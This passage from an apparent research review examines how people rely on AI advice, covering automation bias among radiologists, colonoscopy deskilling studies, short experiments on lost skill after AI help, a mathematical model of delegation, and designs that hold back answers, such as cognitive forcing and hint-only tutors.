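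The results were less encouraging in an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who hired 181 professional recruiters to evaluate 44 job applications for mathematical ability (Collins 2024, *Human-AI collaboration*). According to Agarwal and colleagues' summary, more precise AI assessments reduced the recruiters' effort by nearly 40%, and their overall accuracy was higher when the AI was less precise. The loss of effort therefore outweighed the benefit of better information.

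Better advice reduced effort in both experiments, but by different amounts. Whether that matters depends on how much people would otherwise have contributed, and they may have less to contribute as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o in their task, the best policy would still give people some of the statements, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI.

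### How often wrong advice misleads doctors

When a filter makes people act on more alerts, they also act on more of the false ones that remain. Experiments with doctors suggest that this risk is large, especially for beginners.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which made the supposed AI seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly, as reported in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review.

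| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The run of 10 correct suggestions resembles what users see when a filter hides a system's early mistakes. But the experiment had no group whose AI started badly, so it can't show that the good start made radiologists less careful. Some of the gap between the figures for right and wrong advice must also come from the right advice helping. A real product that was wrong 30% of the time would be unusually poor.

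In another experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, with and without AI. On some scans, the AI wrongly marked harmless features. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable 63% of the time without the AI, but only 23% of the time with it. The rate fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. These percentages come from only 30 readings per group, but they suggest that false alarms can mislead beginners and cause people who have seen too many to stop paying attention. A filter could help with both problems.

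Errors like these also reach patients. *Black Box Warning* (2023) cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and patients received drugs they didn't need in 10%. It also cites another study in which mistaken alerts in prescribing software increased the total number of prescribing errors.

Advice can also change how sure doctors feel without changing their diagnosis. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked trainee radiologists why they revised their assessments of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. The paper suggests that this may be "passive reassurance", since it need not involve another look at the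 image. The absence of an alert could reassure people in the same way.

Checking language models' advice may be even harder, because fluent, assured wording can convey more confidence than an answer deserves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, calls this concern plausible but found no studies that had tested it directly. People seem to defer more when advice is hard to verify, according to another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Similarly, the students Manzey and colleagues tested made 98% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91% for the most complex.

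The same review describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them 10 times as likely to decide accurately (presumably this means the odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold). When the advice was wrong, accuracy was lower than with no advice.

Randomised trials with language models have also found doctors underusing good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) summarises one in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning about written cases, although GPT-4 did well on its own. A later trial, which gave doctors information in stages, found a modest improvement. In the 2026 paper's own trial, an AI offered suggestions while doctors were still talking to a simulated patient, and the doctors showed signs of over-relying on it. Timing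 may matter, because a doctor who hasn't yet formed an opinion has less to compare with the AI's suggestion.

### What happened when AI decided how many radiologists looked

Routine breast screening in Sweden provides a much larger test. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to screening with or without AI support, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, according to *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

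In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it, as Lund University explains. It also marked suspicious areas. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the AI removed some second readings without hiding any mammograms from radiologists. Interim results had shown that radiologists had 44% less reading to do, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

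If radiologists had become careless about mammograms the AI rated low-risk, more women should have been diagnosed with cancer between screenings. HealthDay (2026) reported a slightly lower rate of these interval cancers with AI support, 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it. That is about 82 women compared with 93, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The result is good evidence that the new arrangement as a whole didn't miss more of these cancers.

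The interval rate is a better guide to complacency than the rise in detection from 73.8% to 80.5%. Those percentages are the share of cancers found at screening rather than in the interval afterwards. The reported figures imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI support and 260 without, so the AI group had about 80 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer in the interval. Many of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light before the next screening. Finding them early may have saved some women's lives and led to unnecessary treatment for others, but it isn't evidence of how carefully radiologists read the mammograms that the AI rated as low-risk.

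The overall result could also hide some complacency. The AI's marks may have helped radiologists find cancers in high-risk mammograms while single readers missed a few more in low-risk ones. But complacency should be limited when radiologists are focused on reading mammograms rather than monitoring them alongside other work, as they were here, and two radiologists still read the riskiest cases.

A nurse who handles filtered alerts while caring for several patients is more like the people in Parasuraman and colleagues' flight simulation. The results from Sweden may not apply to that nurse, or to a screening programme that lets AI clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist reading them. In such a programme, a cancer the AI missed would usually go undetected until the woman developed symptoms or came back for her next screening.

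## Do people lose skill after long use of AI assistance?

People who check an AI's work less also get less practice at the task. They may become worse at it over time, and the decline may go unnoticed until the AI is unavailable or makes a mistake. The evidence for this is mixed. After four Polish clinics introduced AI, experienced doctors there found fewer growths when working without it than they had before, but a Norwegian trial found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Randomised experiments have found small losses after only minutes of help, but that is too short a time to show a lasting loss of skill.

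### What would count as evidence

In July 2026, Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, defined a measure of what happens when people lose access to an AI they have been using:

skilling effect = (unaided performance now, after AI help with every earlier decision) − (unaided performance now, with no AI help at any point)

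Nobody can observe both a person's skill after long use of AI and the skill that same person would have had without it, so researchers have to compare similar groups, ideally formed at random. Comparing people's unaided performance before and after they used the AI is much easier, but it misleads if anything else has changed. An invented example shows two ways this comparison can give the wrong answer.

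| | Before | After a year with AI, now without it | After a year without AI | Before-and-after change | Skilling effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees who are still learning | 60% | 66% | 70% | +6 | −4 |
| Experienced doctors whose cases get harder | 80% | 74% | 74% | −6 | 0 |

The trainees would have learned more without the AI, even though they seem to have benefited from it. The experienced doctors seem to have lost skill by using it, but their scores would have fallen anyway. A change in workload can also give a false impression of how AI affects skill.

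Many trials randomly give a doctor AI help with some patients but not others. This makes the patients comparable, but the same doctor treats both groups. If using the AI makes doctors worse at working alone, it will look more helpful than it is, because the unaided patients are treated by doctors whose skill has already declined. Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of the 274 trials they reviewed dealt with behaviour that changes over repeated use. They recommend trials in which some people always have the AI, some never have it, and the rest gain or lose it at different times.

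The measure records only how well people perform, so a decline could mean that they have lost an ability or that they have just stopped trying as hard.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after.

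The 19 doctors averaged 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% (145 of 648). This was a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians and found it only in this study.

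The study had no similar centres that went without AI over the same months, so it lacks half of the comparison that Wang and Baiocchi's standard requires. Several other things changed at the Polish centres. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Poland had suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, said that doctors with a fuller schedule may have had less time or been more tired. Data on how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel would have helped to test this explanation, but the researchers had none.

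The patients also changed, though their recorded differences explain little of the fall in detection. Their median age dropped from 62 to 59, which should have lowered detection, since doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. But for age alone to explain the result, the share of older patients would have had to fall by about 29 percentage points, which doesn't fit such a small change in the median. The share of men rose, which should have increased detection. Adjusting for age and sex left the estimate almost unchanged. However, the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients, and statistical adjustment can't correct for unrecorded differences.

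Detection fell most where it had been highest. At the centre that started at 39.7%, it fell 12.1 points. The five women among the doctors started at 37.5% and ended at 22.4%, the same as the men, and they account for roughly two thirds of the overall fall. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Regression could explain why some centres fell further than others. It explains the overall fall less well, because detection fell at all four centres, and each would have had to start with an unusually good three months.

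On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, more than on days without it but fewer than before the AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors had become worse at working alone and that the AI made up for only part of the loss. If so, earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided skill had already declined from using it. But the figures would look the same if the later patients had fewer adenomas and the AI helped doctors find a few more of them.

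The number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, from 0.062 per colonoscopy before to 0.063 after. We would expect this if less attentive doctors missed small growths but still noticed large ones. There were too few advanced adenomas to say much more, since the confidence interval ranges from a decrease of about half to an increase of about half.

Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they may have changed their habits instead. An experiment by Troya and colleagues gives this idea some support. It found that doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was looking for growths. Someone who gets used to waiting for the AI's marks might keep searching less thoroughly on days without them.

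A change in habits may have benefits as well as drawbacks. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the Polish study, calls it "skill reallocation". Doctors who leave some of the searching to AI can pay more attention to seeing the whole bowel and deciding which growths matter. The letter argues that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. It offers no evidence that the Polish doctors redirected their attention this way. In their published reply, Budzyń and two co-authors called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to test whether the effect is real.

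### What happened in Norway after the AI was removed

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
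|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth were 0.93 times as high at the end as at the start, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The equivalent figure in the Polish study was 0.70. A loss that large is unlikely in the Norwegian study, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth. The Norwegian data are still consistent with a fall of up to about 5 percentage points.

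Both results may be right, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after people stop using the AI. A temporary loss would fit a change in habits better than a loss of ability. But the experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to be affected.

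The trial also lacked a group that never used AI. The inexperienced doctors' detection rate appeared to rise from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise disappeared when the analysis accounted for which doctor performed each colonoscopy, because the three who had found the fewest growths at the start did few colonoscopies in the last phase. On average, the group's last-phase colonoscopies took place 17 months after their first-phase ones, so the doctors might have been expected to improve. If they would have improved without AI, the flat result hides a harmful effect of AI on their learning. But earlier studies differ on when improvement stops. In one, trainees' detection rates levelled off after 300 colonoscopies, and the doctors in this group had done between 100 and 1,000 before the trial began.

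Other observational studies have more encouraging results. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a three-year study reassuring because doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. But growing experience over three years could hide a loss of skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI later performed better than those who trained without it. The study included only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could easily explain the result.

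### Experiments that take the AI away

Randomised experiments provide the comparison that the colonoscopy studies lack, but over a much shorter time. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, with 1,222 people in total and each lasting about 10 to 15 minutes. In the first, people worked on 12 fraction problems. Some could ask GPT-5, which had been given the solutions, while the control group worked alone. The AI was then removed without warning, and everyone was given three more problems. People who had used the AI got 57% of these right and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% in the control group.

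Much of that gap may come from whom the researchers excluded. They removed people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass this test by copying its answers. In total, they excluded 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group. On the extreme assumption that everyone excluded would have failed all three final problems, both groups would have scored about 55%, and the 17-point difference would disappear.

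The second experiment fixed this problem by testing everyone on three easy problems before the AI appeared. The researchers excluded about 12% of each group, and the gap shrank. Among the remaining 585 people, those who had used the AI got 71% of the final problems right, compared with 77% in the control group, a statistically significant difference. Those who had used the AI also skipped slightly more problems (10% compared with 7%), though that difference could easily be due to chance. Liu and colleagues report the same pattern of worse performance and less persistence in the third experiment, which used reading comprehension.

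The loss was concentrated among people who used the AI to get answers directly.

| How people said they used the AI | Share of the AI group | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group, with no AI | – | 77% | 7% |

People chose how to use the AI, so we can't conclude from these results that asking for hints is safe and asking for answers is harmful. People who ignored the AI (third row) did much better than the control group, although neither group had any help. This is probably because people who felt able to manage without AI were better at fractions or more motivated. The opposite may have been true of those who asked for answers, although the groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems.

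The comparison between the whole AI group and the control group doesn't have this weakness, and it comes close to measuring the skilling effect as Wang and Baiocchi define it. But it measures the effect of missing about 10 minutes of practice at a skill that people learned at school. Effort probably also played a part, because payment didn't depend on correct answers and people who had just lost the AI's help had little reason to keep trying. Liu and colleagues urge caution about generalising their findings to all tasks. They also cite research on real courses. Barcaui (2025) found that undergraduates did worse after AI-assisted coursework, and Bastani and colleagues (2025) found the same for high school students who practised maths with GPT-4, though a tutor version did less harm.

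In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 people logic puzzles in which clues determined the order of six objects. Participants had a reason to keep trying because they earned a bonus for each puzzle they solved. Everyone worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, then alone again. One group had no AI. The others could ask an AI to reveal an object's position, but lost 0.10 or 0.18 points per request. A solved puzzle earned 1 point.

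All three groups improved. The group without AI placed 1.95 more objects correctly per minute at the end than at the start, compared with 1.66 for those with expensive help and 1.32 for those with cheap help. The difference between no help and cheap help is only weak evidence of an effect, because it passes only a lenient statistical test. If AI had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about one time in five. About 40% of those who could ask for help never did, which would make any effect harder to detect.

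People who had been given easy access to AI help took an average of 112 seconds per puzzle afterwards, compared with 92 seconds for the group without AI. Accuracy was about the same in all groups. The result describes slower learning, not the loss of a skill people already had.

In Wu and colleagues' study, people improved more if they spent a larger share of their time on each puzzle working alone before first asking for help. Once the analysis accounted for that share, the number of requests made no difference. As in the fractions experiment, people chose how to behave, so this can't establish that working alone longer caused the improvement, but it fits the idea that AI harms learning when it replaces practice.

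The puzzles also show that performance with AI is a poor guide to skill. When Wu and colleagues used scores from the middle phase to predict scores in the last phase, their predictions were too high for people who had used AI and too low for those who hadn't. An employer who sees only AI-assisted work would likewise overestimate the workers' skill.

### Can people improve by using AI?

For years, chess players have had access to AI programs far stronger than any human, and many use them to study games they have finished. After a game on the website Lichess, a player can ask such a program to rate every move and show the best alternative. Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, analysed 403,010 games that 52,251 people played against bots on the site. They scored the accuracy of players' moves from 0 to 100, and the average was 88.

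At first sight, the benefit seems to depend on which games people study. Each loss a player had analysed was associated with a 0.05-point increase in accuracy, and each analysed win with a 0.05-point decrease. But players analysed 21% of their wins and only 11% of their losses. Stronger players were more willing to analyse their losses.

Both effects disappeared when Riedl and Bogert corrected for self-selection. Motivated players study their defeats and also improve for other reasons, such as practising more. Riedl and Bogert conclude that these players would have learned just as much without the AI. The corrected results don't support de Jong's summary of the study, which says that the way players used feedback determined whether they improved.

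The study's correction for motivation relies partly on whether a player had ever used the feature before. The researchers treated prior use as a sign that the player knew the feature existed, but more motivated players probably discover it sooner. The study is therefore good evidence that the simple correlation is misleading, but weaker evidence that the true effect is zero.

Chess players who use AI to study their finished games still have to choose every move themselves during play. The AI adds feedback without taking away practice, so there is less reason to expect a loss of skill than when an AI marks growths during a colonoscopy or solves a fraction problem on request.

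### How small differences in reliance could grow

Studies that last minutes or months can't show how years of AI use would affect skill. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) explores this with a mathematical model. In the model, a person faces many similar tasks and hands some to an AI. If the AI does better than the person, they hand over more. They then practise less, their skill falls, and the AI looks even better by comparison.

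Let s be the person's skill and a the AI's skill, both between 0 and 1, and let q be the share of tasks handed over. The model's two equations are

change in s = s(1 − s) × [(1 − q)(1 − s) − Δqs]

change in q = κq(1 − q) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

In the first equation, (1 − q)(1 − s) is what the person learns from the tasks they still do themselves. Learning slows as skill approaches 1, because there are fewer mistakes to learn from. Δqs is the skill they lose by not practising, and Δ sets how fast it fades. The second equation compares the average loss from the person's mistakes, (1 − s)², with the average loss from the AI's, (1 − a)². Reliance rises when the AI's average loss is smaller, and κ sets how quickly. The factors in front of the brackets keep s and q between 0 and 1.

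In the paper's standard example, a is 0.5, Δ is 2 and κ is 3. A person with a skill of 0.5 is as good as the AI, so their reliance on it doesn't change. If they hand over a third of their tasks, they also learn as much as they forget. But this balance is unstable, so a small change in skill or reliance can push them further and further from it.

The table follows three people who start with a skill of 0.5. At each step, they move by half the change the equations give. The first person starts by handing over 30% of tasks to the AI, and the second starts at 37%. The third also starts at 30% but believes the AI's skill is 0.6 when it is 0.5.

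| Step | Starts at 30%: skill, share handed over | Starts at 37%: skill, share handed over | Starts at 30% and overrates the AI: skill, share handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 30% | 0.50, 37% | 0.50, 30% |
| 10 | 0.56, 23% | 0.43, 47% | 0.34, 75% |
| 20 | 0.72, 5% | 0.19, 96% | 0.09, nearly 100% |
| 30 | 0.86, under 1% | 0.07, nearly 100% | 0.05, nearly 100% |

For the second person, the bracket in the first equation starts at 0.63 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.37 × 0.5, or −0.055. Multiplying by s(1 − s), which is 0.25, and halving the result gives a fall in skill of about 0.007. This tiny fall makes the person slightly worse than the AI, so they hand over a little more at the next step. For the first person, the same calculation gives a small rise in skill, so they hand over a little less.

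The divergence happens only because people adjust how much they rely on AI in response to results. If the first two people kept handing over 30% and 37% of their tasks forever, their skill would settle at 0.54 and 0.46, and the difference between them would stay small.

The loop is hard to notice because handing over tasks helps at first. Someone with a skill of 0.4 who works alone has an average loss of 0.36. Handing over 30% of tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.5 reduces this to about 0.33. Huang and Vishnoi prove that anyone who starts worse than the AI will eventually do worse with it than they would have by practising alone.

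They also prove that a better AI makes it easier to fall into the low-skill outcome. If the AI's skill is 0.8, the balance point moves to a skill of 0.8 with 11% of tasks handed over. Anyone with a skill below 0.8 who hands over more than 11% of their tasks ends up handing over almost all of them.

The model is a warning about what could happen, not a forecast. It assumes that practice eventually makes everyone perfect and that unused skill fades to nothing, neither of which is likely for a doctor with 27 years' experience. If practice doesn't make people better than the AI, relying on the AI may not worsen their results while it is available. The lost skill then matters only when they have to work alone or catch the AI's mistakes. The low-skill outcome remains in several other versions of the model that the paper tests, although skill settles above zero in the version where people learn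 something from the AI's work.

The evidence is stronger for parts of the loop than for the loop as a whole. The puzzle experiment fits the assumption that people improve less when AI does the work for them. The assumption that reliance rises gradually with success is more doubtful, because the students Manzey and colleagues tested seemed to rely on their diagnostic aid from the start. Nobody has yet shown that people who start out similar diverge in the way the table describes. Stronger chess players did make better use of AI feedback, but this could be because they were more motivated.

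### How adjusted advice could affect the loop

None of the studies discussed here followed people through weeks or months of adjusted advice, so we can only infer how it affects their skill.

In the model, an adjustment that makes the AI seem better than it is speeds up the loop. The third person in the table is caught in this loop, but would have become highly skilled with an accurate view of the AI. By step 10, they hand over 75% of their tasks and are less skilled than the AI really is, so their skill keeps falling even if they then correct their belief. Overstated confidence could therefore have a lasting effect on users' skill even if they learn to discount it.

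Adjustments that mislead nobody can also speed up the loop. Filtering out false alarms makes the remaining alerts more worth following, much as a better AI would. The adjustments that most improve today's decisions could therefore do the most harm to how well people later perform without the AI.

The risk of losing skill also depends on whether people work out an answer before seeing the AI's advice. People in Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiments answered every question before seeing the advice, so they still practised, and overstating the AI's confidence would have reduced their practice less. The risk is greater for someone who asks a chatbot first and never works out an answer, or who stops looking for growths that the AI hasn't marked.

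Some adjustments would probably slow the loop. In the model, people who underestimate the AI are less likely to end up with low skill. Understating the AI's confidence might have this effect, and so might raising objections when users trust the AI very highly, as Srinivasan and Thomason's assistant did. But these adjustments also increase under-reliance. That may be acceptable for a trainee who will later have to work alone, but it is harder to justify when a patient's diagnosis depends on today's decision.

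## Can the system protect judgement by holding back its answer?

People get more practice if they have to work something out before an AI gives them the answer. A system can ask for the user's own answer first, make them wait, or offer hints instead of a solution. These methods hold back information that would make the current task easier, in the hope that people will judge the advice better or learn more. In one experiment, people accepted bad advice less often when the system used such methods. In a large school experiment, an ordinary chatbot harmed students' exam results. Giving hints avoided that harm, but students who got them learned no more than classmates without AI. Many people also avoid this kind of help when they can get a straight answer.

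### Making people decide, wait or ask first

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs make doctors stop and reconsider their first impression. The argument for using it with AI is that people rarely examine each recommendation, and instead follow or ignore the AI based on a general opinion of how good it is. Adding an explanation may not help, because checking it takes effort and its mere presence can make the AI seem competent.

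Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three kinds of cognitive forcing in a roughly 15-minute online experiment with 199 people. For each photo of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Two ordinary designs showed its suggestion and an explanation straight away. The three forcing designs made people click to see the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.

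The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient. The last column is calculated from the other two, using the fact that the AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals.

| | Meals the AI got wrong | All meals | Meals the AI got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% | 40% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 56% | 72% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% | 67% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on the AI's wrong choice of ingredient from 64% to 48%. But people with no AI did far better on the same meals, so forcing undid a little less than half of the harm from using the AI. Over-reliance on the AI's whole decision, including the replacement ingredient, fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

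Accuracy across all meals hardly changed, because people who had to think first also seem to have rejected more good suggestions. Their accuracy rose 19 percentage points where the AI was wrong and fell about 5 where it was right. At those rates, cognitive forcing improves decisions overall only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. The 5-point loss is a rough estimate, so the threshold could be quite different, but a very accurate AI makes few mistakes for people to catch.

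Buçinca and colleagues also used a short questionnaire to measure how much people enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy such thinking, and from 3% to 6% among people who don't, and the second increase was not statistically significant. But when only the choice of ingredient is counted, the two groups gained similar amounts (21 and 17 percentage points). So the evidence that these designs mainly help people who already like effortful thinking depends on the measure.

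The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. But a similar delay before the advice made little difference in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment. Most experiments on adjusted advice already include a kind of cognitive forcing, because participants give their own answer before they see the advice.

People won't necessarily use a delay to think. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) argues that a fixed wait is an imperfect substitute for checking whether the person has engaged with the task. It cites a study by Qin and colleagues in which writers who came up with ideas alone before getting a language model's help produced more original ideas than those who had the model from the start.

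When access to an AI is limited, some people work around the limit. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026), participants often changed how much help they requested. After a timed lockout, one participant reported, "I just wrote it myself." The paper concludes that such limits make people ask for help less often without making them work with the AI more thoughtfully. The limits are therefore more useful for reducing habitual reliance than for helping people evaluate advice.

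### A tutor that gives hints instead of answers

Holding back an answer may matter more when people are learning than when they are making a single decision. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024, published in a journal in 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly 1,000 maths students at a high school in Turkey.

An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's maths. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students worked on practice problems, then took an exam without notes or laptops. Each exam problem tested the same idea as a practice problem. Both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades, so they had a reason to try hard at each.

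The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice period. One group had only their books and notes. A second could also use GPT Base, a simple chat window like ChatGPT's that ran OpenAI's GPT-4. A third could use GPT Tutor, which ran the same model with instructions to give hints but never the full solution. The table gives average scores, calculated by adding each tool's estimated effect to the score of students without AI.

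| | Practice score | Exam score without AI | Change in exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4% | 32.1% | – |
| GPT Base (ordinary chatbot) | 42.1% | 26.7% | −5.4 points (17% lower) |
| GPT Tutor (hints) | 64.5% | 31.7% | −0.4 points (about 1% lower) |

GPT Tutor avoided the harm GPT Base caused, but it didn't improve learning. Students who used it scored more than twice as high in practice as students without AI, but about the same on the exam. The 95% confidence interval for its effect on the exam runs from about −3 to +2 points, so any benefit is probably small.

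The practice scores may have been so misleading because GPT Tutor's instructions let it tell students whether an answer was right and include the next step in its hints. A student could therefore reach the solution with several hints and still be unable to find it alone.

GPT Tutor and GPT Base differed in more than whether they gave hints or answers. Teachers had written solutions and common mistakes into GPT Tutor's instructions, while GPT Base had to solve the problems itself. When the researchers asked GPT Base "What is the answer?", the most common message from students, it was right only 51% of the time, so some of the harm might have come from wrong answers.

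Bastani and colleagues tested whether faulty reasoning from GPT Base had misled students. If it had, students should have done worse on exam problems that matched the practice problems GPT Base got wrong. The faulty reasoning lowered practice scores, but the researchers found no evidence that it lowered scores on the matching exam problems. They conclude that students mostly copied answers instead of working through the maths. If so, a more accurate chatbot would raise practice scores without preventing the harm to learning.

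Students sent GPT Tutor more messages than the other tool, spent 13% more time with it, and increasingly asked for help or offered their own attempts. But the exam came immediately after practice, so it measured what students learned in one session and can't show how they would have done months later.

*Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (Glessmer, 2026) describes a much longer experiment, in which 216 chess club members trained online at home for 12 weeks. Everyone got the same automatic tips, but one group could also ask the AI for solutions whenever they wanted, according to Poulidis's *Research platform overview*. Knowledge at Wharton reports that this group improved by 30%, while the group that got only the tips improved by 64%.

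This is stronger evidence that withholding answers can help, because the two groups differed only in whether they could request more help and the study followed them for three months. But the study had no group without AI, so it can't show that the automatic tips were better than ordinary practice.

In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) studied 334 university students preparing for an exam, with payment for good results. Some had only the textbook, some could use an AI tutor after first reading on their own, and others had unrestricted access to the tutor. The researchers found that AI tutoring improved students' learning without reducing the effort they put into reading. Harm from a chatbot in one school therefore isn't a reason to expect harm from every AI tutor.

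### Does the style of advice make people think?

A system could also give advice in a form that requires some thought. *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight styles of advice in an hour-long online experiment with 98 people. Participants judged whether each of 40 claims was true, then could ask for advice and change their answer before learning the correct one. They asked for advice 77% of the time.

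| Style of advice | What it did | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Stated the key fact | Significant gain |
| Step by step | Explained how the facts led to a conclusion | Gain of 21.6 points |
| Absurd | Mixed facts with obvious nonsense | Gain of 17.7 points |
| Distorted | Removed or altered key information | Gain of 13.2 points |
| Misleading | Used a plausible but wrong framing | Significant gain |
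| Distracting context | Surrounded the facts with extra information | Gain of 10.3 points, not significant |
| Alternative readings | Raised competing interpretations | No significant gain |
| Socratic | Asked probing questions | No improvement |

Average accuracy rose from 56% before advice to 72% afterwards. The paper's results are inconsistent about which style worked best, with the step-by-step explanation listed as best in one place and direct advice in another. Surprisingly, advice containing deliberate absurdities also helped, while Socratic questions did not.

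The absurd advice may have worked because it still contained useful facts. One example described noble gases as generous members of high society, but it also included the facts a reader needed to judge the claim that they are odourless and have low reactivity. A Socratic question such as "How are Nike and ASICS connected?" helps only someone who already knows the answer or can work it out. People took about 18 seconds longer with Socratic questions than with direct advice, but the extra time didn't make them more accurate.

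The comparison between styles has a serious weakness because Sabouri and colleagues used a different set of five claims for each style, and every participant saw each claim in the same style. If the claims paired with absurd advice were easier to correct, that style would look effective whatever its wording. The researchers chose claims of similar difficulty, but five are too few to cancel out differences in how easy they are to explain. To separate the effect of style from that of the claim, an experiment would have to show the same claim in different styles to different people.

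The results are harder to interpret because 26 of the 40 claims were false. Someone who answered "false" every time would have been right 65% of the time, compared with 56% for participants before they saw advice. Strange or misleading advice could raise accuracy just by making people suspicious of everything. Sabouri and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call the study an exploratory probe. It offers ideas to test but doesn't justify adding nonsense to a real assistant's advice.

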